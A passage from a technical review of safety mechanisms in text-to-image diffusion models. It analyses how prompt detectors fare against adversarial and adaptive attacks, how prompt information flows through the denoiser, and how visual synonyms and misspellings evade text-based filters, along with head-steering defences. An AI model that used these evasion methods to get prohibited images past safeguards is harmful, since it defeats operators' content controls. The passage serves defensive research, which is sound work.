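Such a classifier could do well by recognising odd text without recognising any prohibited concept. Prompts with injected symbols look like gibberish, while the harmless prompts in SafeGuider's training were ordinary captions. Even the more natural adversarial prompts may differ from captions in style. One that Qi and colleagues print ends with an artist's name and an art website, which often appear in users' prompts but rarely in captions. Their harmless examples include a few with sensitive words in innocent contexts, such as a medical training exercise, but the false-alarm tests again used captions. Better controls would be harmless prompts with artistic style notes, and garbled prompts that produce harmless images, such as those that turn a backpack into a cabin.

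Liu and colleagues came closer to such a control. They had a language model rewrite each unsafe prompt to remove only the unsafe concept, so that the two versions matched in subject and style. When they plotted CLIP's vectors for these pairs in two dimensions, safe and unsafe prompts were mixed together. Much of the clear clustering in Qi and colleagues' plots may therefore come from differences in style. But CLIP's vectors still contained information about the unsafe concept, because the two kinds of prompt separated well after Liu and colleagues trained a small extra network on top of the unchanged encoder. Their detector classified 86.7 per cent of prompts correctly with the original wording, 82.4 per cent with synonyms and 81.9 per cent with text from the search program.

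Other tests of that detector are much less encouraging. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set several detectors so that each flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts. At that setting, Latent Guard and GuardT2I caught only about 40 per cent of unsafe prompts, averaged over sexual and violent content, while a detector that reads signals inside the denoiser caught 92 to 96 per cent. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Latent Guard caught 52 per cent of the sexual prompts in a collection with injected symbols but 20 per cent in a collection of natural prompts, while GuardT2I caught 85 and 50 per cent respectively. This fits the suspicion that odd text is easier to catch, although the natural prompts may also be milder. Li and colleagues did not test SafeGuider.

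### When the attacker knows the detector

A fixed set of adversarial prompts tests a detector against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Qi and colleagues also tested SafeGuider against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows both the detector and the image model. They used a single collection of prompts with injected symbols and counted an attempt as successful only if the prompt passed the classifier and produced an unsafe image. Without adaptation, 0.46 per cent of attempts succeeded. Inserting extra end tokens made no difference.

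They then used a search program to find prompts that would produce unsafe content and get past the classifier, varying the weight given to each goal. At best, 1.84 per cent of the prompts did both. When the search optimised only for evasion, 7.34 per cent of the prompts got through, but most of these had become harmless. Only 13.33 per cent of them still produced an unsafe picture, for an overall success rate of 0.98 per cent.

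Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, found a similar conflict with a different detector. It learns only from harmless prompts and flags unusual ones, meaning those whose vectors lie more than a learned distance from a fixed centre. As an adaptive search put more weight on evasion, the share of attacks that the detector caught fell from 99 to 12 per cent. Maljkovic and colleagues argue that the prompts lost most of their harmful content in the process, but they give examples rather than a count of unsafe pictures.

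These results are reassuring but limited. Qi and colleagues tried one kind of search on one collection, and a failed search does not prove that no successful prompt exists. Evading the detector prevents the unsafe picture only to the extent that the detector and the denoiser rely on the same information. SafeGuider uses a single summary vector, while the denoiser uses 77 vectors. The prompt "a man without glasses" showed that a word's own vector can be enough to produce the object, so the picture may be unsafe even when the summary vector looks harmless.

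Reading more of the embedding seems to help detection. Liu and colleagues' detector weighs the vectors of the individual tokens. With a simpler layer in place of this weighing, its score for separating safe from unsafe prompts (where 0.5 is chance) fell only slightly for prompts with the original wording, from 0.985 to 0.975. For prompts that a search program had disguised, it fell from 0.908 to 0.818.

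## The denoiser: where and when the text takes effect

A detector such as SafeGuider checks the text embedding once, before denoising starts, but the denoiser uses it at every step. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, 16 cross-attention layers each use the embedding's 77 vectors once per step, which makes 800 uses for a picture generated in 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion, most of the prompt's effect comes in the early steps, and some layers influence a given feature much more than others. A safeguard that acts only at certain steps or layers therefore has to act at those that most affect the content it targets.

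### Shape first, detail later

Researchers commonly assume that the denoiser settles the overall shape of a picture first and fills in the details later. *Erase but Preserve* (2026), a paper on removing copyrighted cartoon characters from image models, still starts from this assumption. Yi and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,600 short prompts such as "a blue bird" and 1,000 longer ones. They compared the outlines in the words' attention maps with those in the finished picture and found that the two became similar early in the process. In their example, the maps have recognisable shapes after 10 of 50 steps.

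The explanation lies in how noise hides a picture. Any picture can be broken down into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, which give the overall shape, and high frequencies are rapid changes, such as texture. Gaussian noise has about the same power at every frequency, but pictures have far more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Let S be the picture's power at some frequency and N the noise's. In the mixture that the denoiser receives at step t, the picture is stronger than the noise at that frequency when

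aₜ · S > (1 − aₜ) · N, or equivalently aₜ > 1 / (1 + S/N)

During generation, aₜ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If the picture has 99 times the noise's power at some low frequency, it stands out from the noise at that frequency once aₜ passes 0.01. At a high frequency where the two are equally strong, it stands out only once aₜ passes 0.5. Measurements by Yi and colleagues confirmed that the lowest 20 per cent of frequencies recovered sooner than the rest.

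### End tokens against words

If the shape forms first, the vectors that the denoiser relies on early should have the most influence on what the picture shows. To identify these vectors, Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens within 3,000 pairs of prompts. One hybrid had the word vectors of "a brown chair" and the end token of "a blue bird". They also swapped the copies of the end token that version 1.5 uses as padding, which replaced 73 of the 77 vectors for a three-word prompt.

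They scored each picture against both prompts using CLIP and BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about a picture, such as whether it shows a blue bird. They also ran two variants, exchanging the end tokens only when computing the cross-attention keys in one and only when computing the values in the other.

| Exchanged in cross-attention | CLIP score: prompt of the words | CLIP score: prompt of the end tokens | BLIP-VQA: prompt of the words | BLIP-VQA: prompt of the end tokens |
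|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 31.3 | 18.8 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values only | 25.4 | 26.3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 23.6 | 27.6 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

After the full exchange, the images matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens better than the prompt that supplied the words. BLIP-VQA gave the same ranking as CLIP, so the result does not depend on CLIP's bias towards the end token.

The words still had some effect. Exchanging only the keys left the pictures almost unchanged, so the top row shows the scores for the prompt a picture follows (31.3) and the one it ignores (18.8). After the full exchange, the prompt that supplied the words scored 23.6, well above 18.8. Yi and colleagues noticed that colours and textures were especially likely to come from the words. They suggest this is because a colour can go on any shape, whereas a chair can't appear where a bird has already formed.

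The end tokens influence the picture partly because there are many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of each prompt, leaving fewer positions for end tokens, the words had more influence on the pictures. In another test, vectors were set to zero instead of exchanged. Doing this to the word vectors lowered the average CLIP score only from 31.1 to 30.0, while doing it to the end-token vectors lowered it to 24.1.

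These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' animal experiment, where the end and padding tokens rarely brought back the dog if the cat's own vector was intact. But the end tokens in that experiment described both a cat and a dog, so they also supported the cat, whereas in the hybrids they describe a different object from the words.

A single word can still override the end tokens, as when Yu and colleagues turned a dog into a cat by replacing one vector. Perhaps the end tokens didn't prevent this because cats and dogs have similar outlines.

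The end tokens have their effect early. In another version of the experiment, Yi and colleagues used the other prompt's end tokens only at the start of denoising, then restored the originals. The pictures followed the substituted tokens almost as closely as before, unless the substitution lasted only the first few steps.

### Taking the text away

Yi and colleagues then removed the whole prompt partway through, using only the denoiser's prediction for an empty prompt from a chosen step onwards. For each setting, they generated 30,000 pictures from ordinary captions. They tried two samplers, the procedures that turn the predicted noise into the next latent: DDIM with 50 steps and DPM-Solver with 25. The table gives the average CLIP score when the final part of the process ran without text. PixArt-Alpha uses a transformer as its denoiser.

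| Share of steps without text, at the end | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, DDIM | 31.04 | 31.00 | 30.89 | 30.49 | 28.17 | 16.68 |
| SD 2.1, DDIM | 31.41 | 31.41 | 31.36 | 31.11 | 29.72 | 16.71 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DDIM | 28.16 | 27.98 | 25.72 | 19.64 | 14.99 | 14.59 |
| PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver | 30.73 | 30.72 | 30.75 | 29.42 | 20.63 | 14.93 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt raised the score from 16.68 to 31.04. Using it for only the first 10 of 50 steps achieved 80 per cent of that gain, and using it for the first 20 achieved 96 per cent. Pictures generated without text in the last 30 steps had an average CLIP similarity of 0.97 to the versions generated with text throughout, compared with 0.54 when the prompt was missing from the start. Removing the text from those 30 steps also made generation 27 per cent faster, because the denoiser no longer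 had to run twice at each one.

Removing the text at the beginning instead did much more damage. After the first 20 or so steps without the prompt, the picture looked little like the normal one.

Yi and colleagues explain the fading influence of the text with a standard identity from probability theory:

∇ log p(zₜ | c) = ∇ log p(zₜ) + ∇ log p(c | zₜ)

Each ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the latent would raise a probability fastest. The first term on the right makes the latent more like pictures in general and corresponds to the prediction without text. The second makes the latent match the text c better and corresponds to the difference between the predictions with and without text, which guidance amplifies. Once the latent clearly contains a blue bird, small changes hardly improve its match with "a blue bird", so the second term becomes small. The measured difference between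 the predictions did shrink as denoising went on.

This timing does not hold for every model. In PixArt-Alpha with DDIM, removing the text from the last 30 of 50 steps reduced the score from 28.16 to 19.64, so the first 20 steps had produced only 37 per cent of the prompt's total effect.

The sampler also matters. With DPM-Solver, the same model kept 92 per cent of the effect with the text removed for the same share of steps. This may be because the two samplers spread their steps differently over the noise levels, so "the last 60 per cent" covers different parts of the process. DDIM may also suit PixArt-Alpha poorly, since its pictures had a lower CLIP score and a worse FID even when the text was present throughout.

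Even for Stable Diffusion, these figures are averages of a coarse measure. A CLIP score can show that a picture still contains a bird on a branch, but it would barely change if the pattern of the feathers changed.

### Restoring one layer at a time

The denoiser has many layers that could carry the prompt's content. Basu and colleagues used the same causal tracing on the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as on its text encoder, restoring one U-Net layer at a time at every denoising step. By their count, the U-Net has 70 layers, of which 16 are cross-attention layers. The others, such as self-attention layers and residual blocks, process the latent without receiving text directly.

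Unlike the text encoder, the U-Net has many decisive locations, with more in its second half than in its first. They differ according to what the caption describes:

- The first self-attention layer restored artistic styles, but not objects, colours or actions.
- A residual block in the first half restored objects.
- The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions, such as an animal running, but not the other three.

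Otherwise, the cross-attention layers mostly failed to restore the content, which surprised Basu and colleagues. It is hard to see how most of these 16 layers could be unimportant if the text enters the U-Net only through them.

The test shows whether restoring one layer is *enough* to change the output. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes the method as a search for sufficient components. Suppose that each of the 16 cross-attention layers adds one unit of evidence for an apple, and that the apple appears if there are at least eight units. The corrupted run has none, and restoring any one layer adds only one, so no apple appears. Every layer would seem unimportant, even though together they provide all the information the U-Net receives about the prompt.

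Blocking one layer at a time in a clean run would not help in this example either, because fifteen units would remain and the apple would still appear. Only restoring or blocking several layers together would show that they matter.

A residual block further along differs because its output in the clean run already combines the contributions of several cross-attention layers, so copying that output restores all of them at once. In a further test that supports this, Basu and colleagues restored the residual block that had worked for objects and replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. In the examples they show, the objects still came back. By that point, the U-Net's internal description of the picture contained enough information to draw the object without further input from the text.

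The style experiment shows only that the first self-attention layer's output can carry the style, which doesn't establish Basu and colleagues' conclusion that the layer stores knowledge about style. This layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so at the first denoising step its output can't contain anything from the prompt. At later steps, it can reflect the prompt only through the latent, which earlier steps have already moved towards a Van Gogh. Copying the layer's output from the clean run therefore transfers information about a partly denoised image that is already in the right style.

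### Changing the text at a few layers

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), avoids part of this problem by intervening where the text enters the denoiser. The researchers left the model uncorrupted and gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a painting". If the house loses its Van Gogh style, those two layers control that style.

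The method tries every group of neighbouring layers, starting with small groups, and picks the one that changes the feature most. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 layers were enough. The pair starting at layer 8 controlled style, and the pair starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, groups of three to five were enough.

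Searching only neighbouring layers keeps the work manageable. For two layers out of 16 there are 15 neighbouring pairs instead of 120, and for five out of 70 there are 66 groups instead of about 12.1 million. However, the search can't find layers that work together but are far apart.

The evidence that these layers control the features is good, but the main figure makes it look stronger than it is. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the changed prompt, from four models. Basu and colleagues report that the raters confirmed the effect in 92.58 per cent of cases. The scale ran from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change), however, and anything above 1 counted as confirmation. The detailed ratings show how much the pictures changed:

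| Feature | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.3% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Facts | 100.0% | 86.7% | 59.2% |

Changing the prompt at a few layers thus usually weakened an artist's style without removing it. This would be expected if several routes carry the style, because the remaining layers still received the artist's name.

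The two studies are compatible because they intervene in different ways. The first restores a single cross-attention layer and leaves the other 15 with corrupted text, which may mask that layer's contribution. The follow-up gives two layers a new prompt at once, and this prompt can compete with the old one. When the two layers receive "a dog" instead of "Snoopy", they stop contributing to Snoopy and start contributing to a different dog.

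*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) applied a similar approach to lettering inside pictures, such as the words on a sign. In SDXL, changing the prompt at too few layers left the lettering as it was, while changing it at too many altered other parts of the picture, in one case removing fish from the scene.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also switched off individual neurons within the layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose the 50 or 100 neurons, out of 1,280, that responded most differently to prompts with and without an artist's name. This reduced the style, more so with 100 neurons than with 50. It also reduced the quality of the pictures, so some of those neurons probably have other uses.

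### What an attention map can show

Attention maps offer an easier way to guess which word produced which part of a picture. The map for "bird" often traces the outline of a bird, but that alone doesn't show that the word put the bird there.

Attention weights don't measure how much content each token supplies, which is one reason to interpret them with caution. Yi and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the start token received more than 90 per cent of the attention on average, at every step. Its vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't contribute any information about what a particular prompt describes. The other 76 positions share less than 10 per cent, an average of at most about 0.13 per cent each, though a word may receive much more in some layers or parts of the picture.

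The start token may instead regulate how strongly the other tokens act. Suppose it has a weight of 0.92 and "dog" has 0.02. Removing the start token from the softmax rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so the weight of "dog" rises to 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. This could explain why blocking the start token changed the pictures so much in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

A second reason is that a map shows only the weights, not the *values* that the layer averages with them. When end tokens were exchanged, swapping only the keys hardly altered the maps or the pictures. Swapping only the values changed what the pictures showed, even though it left the weights in the first cross-attention layer at the first step unchanged.

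The hybrid prompts also produced maps that are easy to misread. When the end tokens decided the object, even the maps of the other prompt's words took on that object's shape. The map for "chair", for instance, traced an object that was not a chair. Such a map shows that the denoiser matched a token to a region of the latent, but not that the token caused what is in that region. The same applies to the first-step maps in which Zhang, Wang and Liu recognised their targets.

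Blocking the tokens that receive the most attention tests more directly what attention weights mean. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports this test in Stable Diffusion 3, whose transformer processes text and image positions together. In the layer where attention was most concentrated, the top position received about 9.5 per cent of it on average. At every step, Wu and Summa found the top position for each attention head and reduced its weight to practically zero.

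Over 553 prompts, the CLIP score (on its scale up to 1) changed by −0.0005, indistinguishable from no change, but the pictures looked different. A stricter version blocked the same position in all heads, and this changed the picture's appearance more than six times as much as blocking a random position. The most-attended tokens therefore influenced which picture the model produced, but not how well it fitted the prompt. Wu and Summa got the same result for the CLIP score with 100 prompts in the middle block of SDXL. Their measures could still miss small errors, such as a colour on the wrong object.

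The start token also does not dominate in every model. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in FLUX.1 the first text position received the most attention in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

Attention maps are still useful for deciding where to intervene. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) uses an attention-based measure to find the layers where a word contributes most to the image positions. It then tests whether those layers cause the content to appear by giving them a neutral prompt and checking whether the content disappears from the picture.

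### Safeguards at particular steps and layers

The timing results imply a limit on what a safeguard can achieve by changing the text late in the process. Suppose an operator bans clocks, and a check of the latent finds a clock after 20 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Blanking the prompt at that point would probably leave the clock in the picture, because the denoiser can finish it from the latent alone. The safeguard would have to stop the process or change the latent.

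Methods that steer the picture away from a concept, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, should have the most effect in the early steps, before the shape is settled. Switching them off afterwards is still risky, because some prohibited content may depend on details that form late, and some visual synonyms come to resemble prohibited pictures only in later steps. A developer also can't choose a cut-off step for one model and reuse it elsewhere, since even changing the sampler changed PixArt-Alpha's behaviour.

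The main difficulty for safeguards that edit layers is that text can influence the image by several routes. Editing two cross-attention layers is quick and disturbs little else, but the other 14 still receive the original text. Editing all 16 covers every point where text enters the denoiser, at least for the wordings the edit was designed for. Neither edit changes the residual blocks and self-attention layers, which helped to draw the concept before and presumably still can if suitable information reaches them. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their own edit to the text encoder leaves the concept in the U-Net, and that an optimised prompt might still make the model draw it.

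Attention weights would be a poor way to detect what the model is generating. A monitor that tracked attention to the word "clock" could miss a clock that came from the end tokens, and it would have nothing to track if the prompt described the clock without naming it.

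## Failures that the text embedding does not show

In Stable Diffusion, a prompt affects the picture only through the text embedding, but a picture can go wrong even when the embedding looks normal. The simplest cause is the random noise that generation starts from, which does not depend on the text.

In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) kept a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" unchanged and searched for starting latents from which the model would draw no recognisable cat. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 80.7 per cent of the failures that the search reported, and only 12.7 per cent of the latents were statistically unlike ordinary Gaussian noise. Some latents led to distorted pictures, even with other prompts, while others led to a natural-looking background with the object missing. Random starting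 latents can also fail. For five fragile categories, including umbrellas and basketballs, they gave unrelated pictures 9.2 per cent of the time in version 1.5 and 2.7 per cent in version 2.1.

These pictures all had the same text embedding, so checking it could not have predicted which ones would fail. The evidence is harder to interpret when the text also changes.

### A vector that turns a cat into a car

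In another experiment from the same study, the researchers appended a vector to "A photo of a cat". They adjusted its numbers step by step, judging each version by the pictures it produced, until Stable Diffusion drew only a car. (Adding the word "car" instead often gives a picture with both a cat and a car.) By CLIP similarity, the altered text was still closer to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546).

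Across 20 kinds of object, 87.5 per cent of the searches on version 2.1 succeeded by human judgement. A search counted as a success if more than 80 of 100 pictures from random starts failed to show the requested object. No random vector met this threshold. Some of the learned vectors also overrode many prompts.

Liu and colleagues take the small effect on the CLIP score as a sign that the vector attacks the diffusion process itself, but the two similarities only weakly support this. Identical texts score 1, so a score of 0.742 means the vector had already turned CLIP's summary by about 42 degrees. The paper also doesn't report how similar the plain cat and car sentences are to each other, so it is unclear whether 0.546 is higher than usual.

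A bigger problem is that the denoiser receives the added vector itself, not just CLIP's summary. If that vector encodes "car" in a form the denoiser responds to, a denoiser working normally will draw a car, just as Stable Diffusion drew a cat when Yu and colleagues replaced a single "dog" vector. Generating a picture from the added vector alone, or running a detector that checks every position, could test this, but the paper reports neither.

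The text encoder also may not have processed the vector at all. The pseudocode for a related search joins such vectors to the encoder's output, which would bypass the encoder. If the car vector entered the same way, the better CLIP training that Liu and colleagues recommend might not help.

There may not be any word that produces such a vector when typed, because each token has a fixed starting vector, whereas the search could set every number in the new vector anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5. Customers of an online service can only type, so they cannot enter the vector, but someone who runs the weights at home can feed it straight into the model. The result therefore matters more for edited models than for prompt filters.

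Liu and colleagues also searched for failures among ordinary sentences. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handles "A photo of a cat and fish", but when the prompt had "a cat fighting fish" instead, 97 per cent of the pictures had no cat, apparently because the model draws the species called fighting fish. They also compared version 2.1 with DeepFloyd, an image model that uses the T5 encoder. On prompts that depend on linking a noun to its verb, such as "a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion failed 90.4 per cent of the time and DeepFloyd 26.5 per cent. On prompts with troublesome actions, the failure rates were much closer, at 66.3 and 50.1 per cent.

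For those actions, Stable Diffusion tended to produce a tidy picture with an object missing, while a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained every object but in a strange or distorted form. Liu and colleagues infer that DeepFloyd's encoder had captured the action but its denoiser couldn't render it. This is plausible, but the two systems differ in both encoder and denoiser, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the difference.

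### Misspellings chosen by their pictures

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tried to separate failures that show in the text embedding from those that don't. They altered Stable Diffusion prompts with typos, lookalike characters and sound-alike spellings, using searches with different goals. One search chose the changes that moved CLIP's text vector furthest from the original. Another chose changes that made the images match the original prompt poorly while keeping the text vector as close to the original as possible.

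They then measured two similarities, both on CLIP's scale of 0 to 100. One compares the altered text with the original text, and the other compares the resulting pictures with the original text. As the searches altered more words, both fell, and the slope of the line relating them gives the exchange rate:

slope = points lost by the pictures / points lost by the text

For typos in a set of 50 simple prompts, the slope was 0.21 when the search targeted only the encoder and 0.46 when it targeted the generation process. When the text loses ten points, the pictures therefore lose about 2.1 points in the first case and 4.6 in the second. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but its worked example and its conclusion agree on this one. The paper also puts the largest gap between slopes at 0.15, which doesn't fit these two figures.)

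Two misspellings can move CLIP's summary of the prompt equally far and do very different damage to the picture. Both reach the denoiser only through the embedding, so the extra damage must come from differences in the embedding that the summary score does not capture, or from small differences to which the denoiser responds strongly. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method attacks the diffusion process as well as the encoder, in the sense that it chooses typos by the pictures they produce.

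The difference in slopes also comes partly from how the searches were designed. The second search was rewarded for ruining the picture while preserving the text's vector, which is the same as rewarding a steep slope. The first could keep changing the text after the picture was ruined. Pictures for such prompts start at a score of about 28, and Yi and colleagues' unrelated pictures still scored between 17 and 19, so the score can fall by only about ten points. After that, further changes to the text make the slope shallower because they barely lower the score.

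### Visual synonyms

Unlike learned vectors and deliberate typos, which are odd inputs, a visual synonym is an ordinary phrase. If an operator bans pictures of snow, the prompt "a garden under white flour" doesn't mention snow, but the picture may well look like a snowy garden.

Huang and colleagues studied such prompts in *AEGIS*, published in July 2026, using sexual and violent content. (Fengpeng Li and colleagues had given the same name to a separate method, for concept erasure, in February.) They define a visual synonym through three matched prompts: an explicit one, the synonym and a harmless control. In the snow example, these could be "a garden under snow", "a garden under white flour" and "a garden under blue flour". The synonym's text embedding has to be closer to the control's than to the explicit prompt's:

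cos(E_syn, E_control) − cos(E_syn, E_explicit) ≥ δ

where δ is a chosen margin above zero. Its picture, on the other hand, has to move away from the control's picture and towards the explicit one.

To follow what happens in between, Huang and colleagues wrote an anchor, a short sentence that names the prohibited content openly. At each layer and step of the denoiser, they measured the cosine similarity S between the internal values for a prompt and those for the anchor. They rescaled the result so that harmless prompts score 0 and explicit prompts score 1:

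r = (S_syn − S_harmless) / (S_explicit − S_harmless)

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the values for the synonyms started close to 0, diverged from those for the harmless prompts midway through the process, and approached those for the explicit prompts late in the process.

The explicit prompts in this measurement came from an existing collection, the synonyms from a language model that reworded harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts from GPT-4o, which wrote simple descriptions. Because the prompts were not written as matched sets of three, the synonyms may differ from the harmless prompts in style and setting as well as in harmful content. The score is also hard to interpret at the start of denoising, when the latent is nearly all noise and there may be little difference between explicit and harmless prompts.

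### A small set of attention heads

Huang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the denoiser that best distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones. They fed the similarities from all layers and steps into a logistic regression with a penalty on the weights η:

loss = Σᵢ [ −yᵢ log ŷᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ) ] + λ Σ |η|

Here yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights were concentrated in early layers for explicit prompts and, for synonyms, in deep cross-attention layers late in the process.

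A second round of the analysis covered individual attention heads, which is possible because a layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions. About 10 per cent of the heads accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the total importance. More heads probably matter than this suggests. The regression used only 120 prompts, while the cross-attention layers alone supply 800 measurements for each prompt. When several measurements carry the same information, the regression's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, so a dropped head may be as involved as one that was kept.

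The selected heads do respond to the right content, though. Huang and colleagues took the top five heads for each concept and collected the 20 generations that most resembled the anchor at each head, giving 100 per concept. With a mix of synonyms and harmless prompts, 96 of the 100 generations for violence and all 100 for nudity were unsafe. With five random heads, the counts were 19 and 9. When the mix included explicit prompts, the counts rose to 100 for both concepts with the top heads, and to 56 and 63 with the random heads. Heads chosen using only synonyms therefore also responded to explicit prompts, which suggests that both kinds of prompt share a route through the denoiser.

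The defence pushes the output v of each selected head away from its output a for the anchor:

v_new = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â, with ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here â is a vector of length 1 in the direction of a. The gate ω is closed when the output has no similarity to the anchor and fully open when the cosine reaches β. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.01 and the strength α to 6 for nudity and 4.5 for violence. Suppose an output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.02. The gate is fully open, and with α = 6 the component along the anchor goes from 0.02 to −5.98. The head's output is now about six times as long and points almost exactly away from the anchor. Huang and colleagues call the method surgical, and it does select specific heads, but it can change their outputs greatly.

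The table gives the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, before and after steering. The heads were selected separately for each model.

| Prompts | SD 1.4 before | SD 1.4 after | SD 2.1 before | SD 2.1 after | FLUX.1 before | FLUX.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, nudity | 98% | 3% | 54% | 2% | 85.4% | 39.7% |
| Synonyms, violence | 65% | 0% | 51% | 4% | 57.9% | 26.3% |
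| Explicit, nudity | 45% | 2% | 33% | 2% | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| Explicit, violence | 13% | 1% | 12% | 1% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

The drop in Stable Diffusion is large, and ordinary pictures hardly got worse. On harmless captions, the CLIP score in version 1.4 fell from 30.85 to 30.21 with the nudity setting and to 30.66 with the violence setting. The zero for violence comes from 121 prompts, so the true rate could still be 2 per cent. In FLUX.1, more than a quarter of the violence synonyms and well over a third of the nudity synonyms still worked.

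Steering the selected heads reduced the attack success rate for synonyms to zero, but so did steering random heads, so that result alone means little. However, steering random heads also ruined the pictures, with an FID of 260 for the nudity setting and 549 for the violence setting, compared with 69 and 67 for the selected heads. The selected heads may be the ones through which the content enters, as Huang and colleagues believe. Or their output for harmless prompts may just rarely resemble the anchor, so the gate stays shut and the pictures are not damaged. A better comparison would use random heads whose output resembles the anchor equally rarely on harmless prompts.

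### What the words still gave away

Huang and colleagues' comparisons only partly support their argument that synonyms defeat text-based safeguards because nothing in the wording or its embedding is unsafe. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these safeguards worked well against violence synonyms, which succeeded 65 per cent of the time without protection, 11 per cent with SafeGuider and 5 per cent with SafeCLIP, a retrained text encoder. Both let through far more of the nudity synonyms, 49 per cent in SafeCLIP's case.

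AdvUnlearn, which also retrains the text encoder, failed to block 17 per cent of the nudity synonyms. When Huang and colleagues added synonyms to its training, that figure fell to zero and the quality of ordinary pictures improved slightly. For violence, the rate fell from 23 to about 7 per cent, but picture quality got somewhat worse. The words must therefore have contained enough information to identify most of these prompts. The original embedding may have contained that information too, in a form that simple cosine similarity doesn't detect.

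Part of the explanation may be that rewording a harmful prompt leaves much of the scene unchanged. One of the violence prompts in the paper still explicitly mentions an injured person. A filter that interprets whole sentences could flag that prompt even without training on visual synonyms. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, however, models retrained on synonyms also distorted harmless pictures that resemble prohibited ones.

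### Decided early, recognisable late

Synonyms converge late, which seems to contradict the finding that the prompt has most of its effect in the early steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing the prompt after 20 of 50 steps hardly changed how well the image matched it. This raises the question of how prohibited content can appear after that point.

It may have been decided early and become recognisable only later. The denoiser's prediction of the noise implies a prediction of the finished latent, which follows from the mixing formula used in training:

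ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε_θ) / √aₜ

*Concept Corrector* (2025), which catches unwanted content during generation, relies on this prediction. The predicted picture already shows structures such as bodies and birds while the noisy latent is still unreadable to a person. Other features, such as Van Gogh's style, become identifiable only in later steps. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to score how well the predicted picture matched the prompt in three recent models. The score rose steeply and then levelled off, bending most sharply after about 11 per cent of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2.

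A garden under flour and a garden under snow have much the same layout, so the early steps could establish pale, soft ground before any measure of "snow" registers it. If so, the two findings are compatible, because one concerns when the text affects the image and the other concerns when a comparison with the anchor can detect the result.

But the text might also determine the object late in denoising. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) describes switching the prompt partway through generation from a dog and a bird to a wolf and a bat. The result showed a wolf and a bat because the new animals fitted the shapes already there. When the early prompt described no flying animal, the switch produced a sitting wolf with bat wings. Visual synonyms have compatible shapes by design, so later steps may still be able to turn one into the other.

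Switching prompts could also answer this question for synonyms. With the seed fixed, one would start with white flour and switch to blue flour after a chosen number of steps, then do the reverse, and have people judge how often the result passes for snow. If the picture still looks snowy after a switch away from white flour at step 20, the early steps had determined that; otherwise, the text still had an effect after the switch. Steering the selected heads only in the early or only in the late steps would also help, but Huang and colleagues steered them at every step, so their results don't show which steps matter.

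There seems to be no published version of this test with visual synonyms. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues ran it with about 800 descriptions of ordinary concepts in five models (*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, 2025). For example, they started with "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "an old person" at various steps, and had a vision-language model judge whether the finished picture showed someone old. They had to add style, weather, season and colour early, but could add age and gender around the middle and accessories even later. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding an accessory with 46 per cent of the denoising process left worked half the time.

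If synonyms behave in the same way, the timing will depend on what creates the resemblance. White flour passes for snow largely because of its colour, so that resemblance would be settled early, whereas one that rests on a small object could still be changed until halfway through denoising. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also had to be introduced earlier than familiar ones, such as a cat in a living room. Sammani and colleagues also tried removing concepts partway through, as a safeguard would need to, but the results were less stable and they did not make removal their main measure.

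### Whether the model has failed at all

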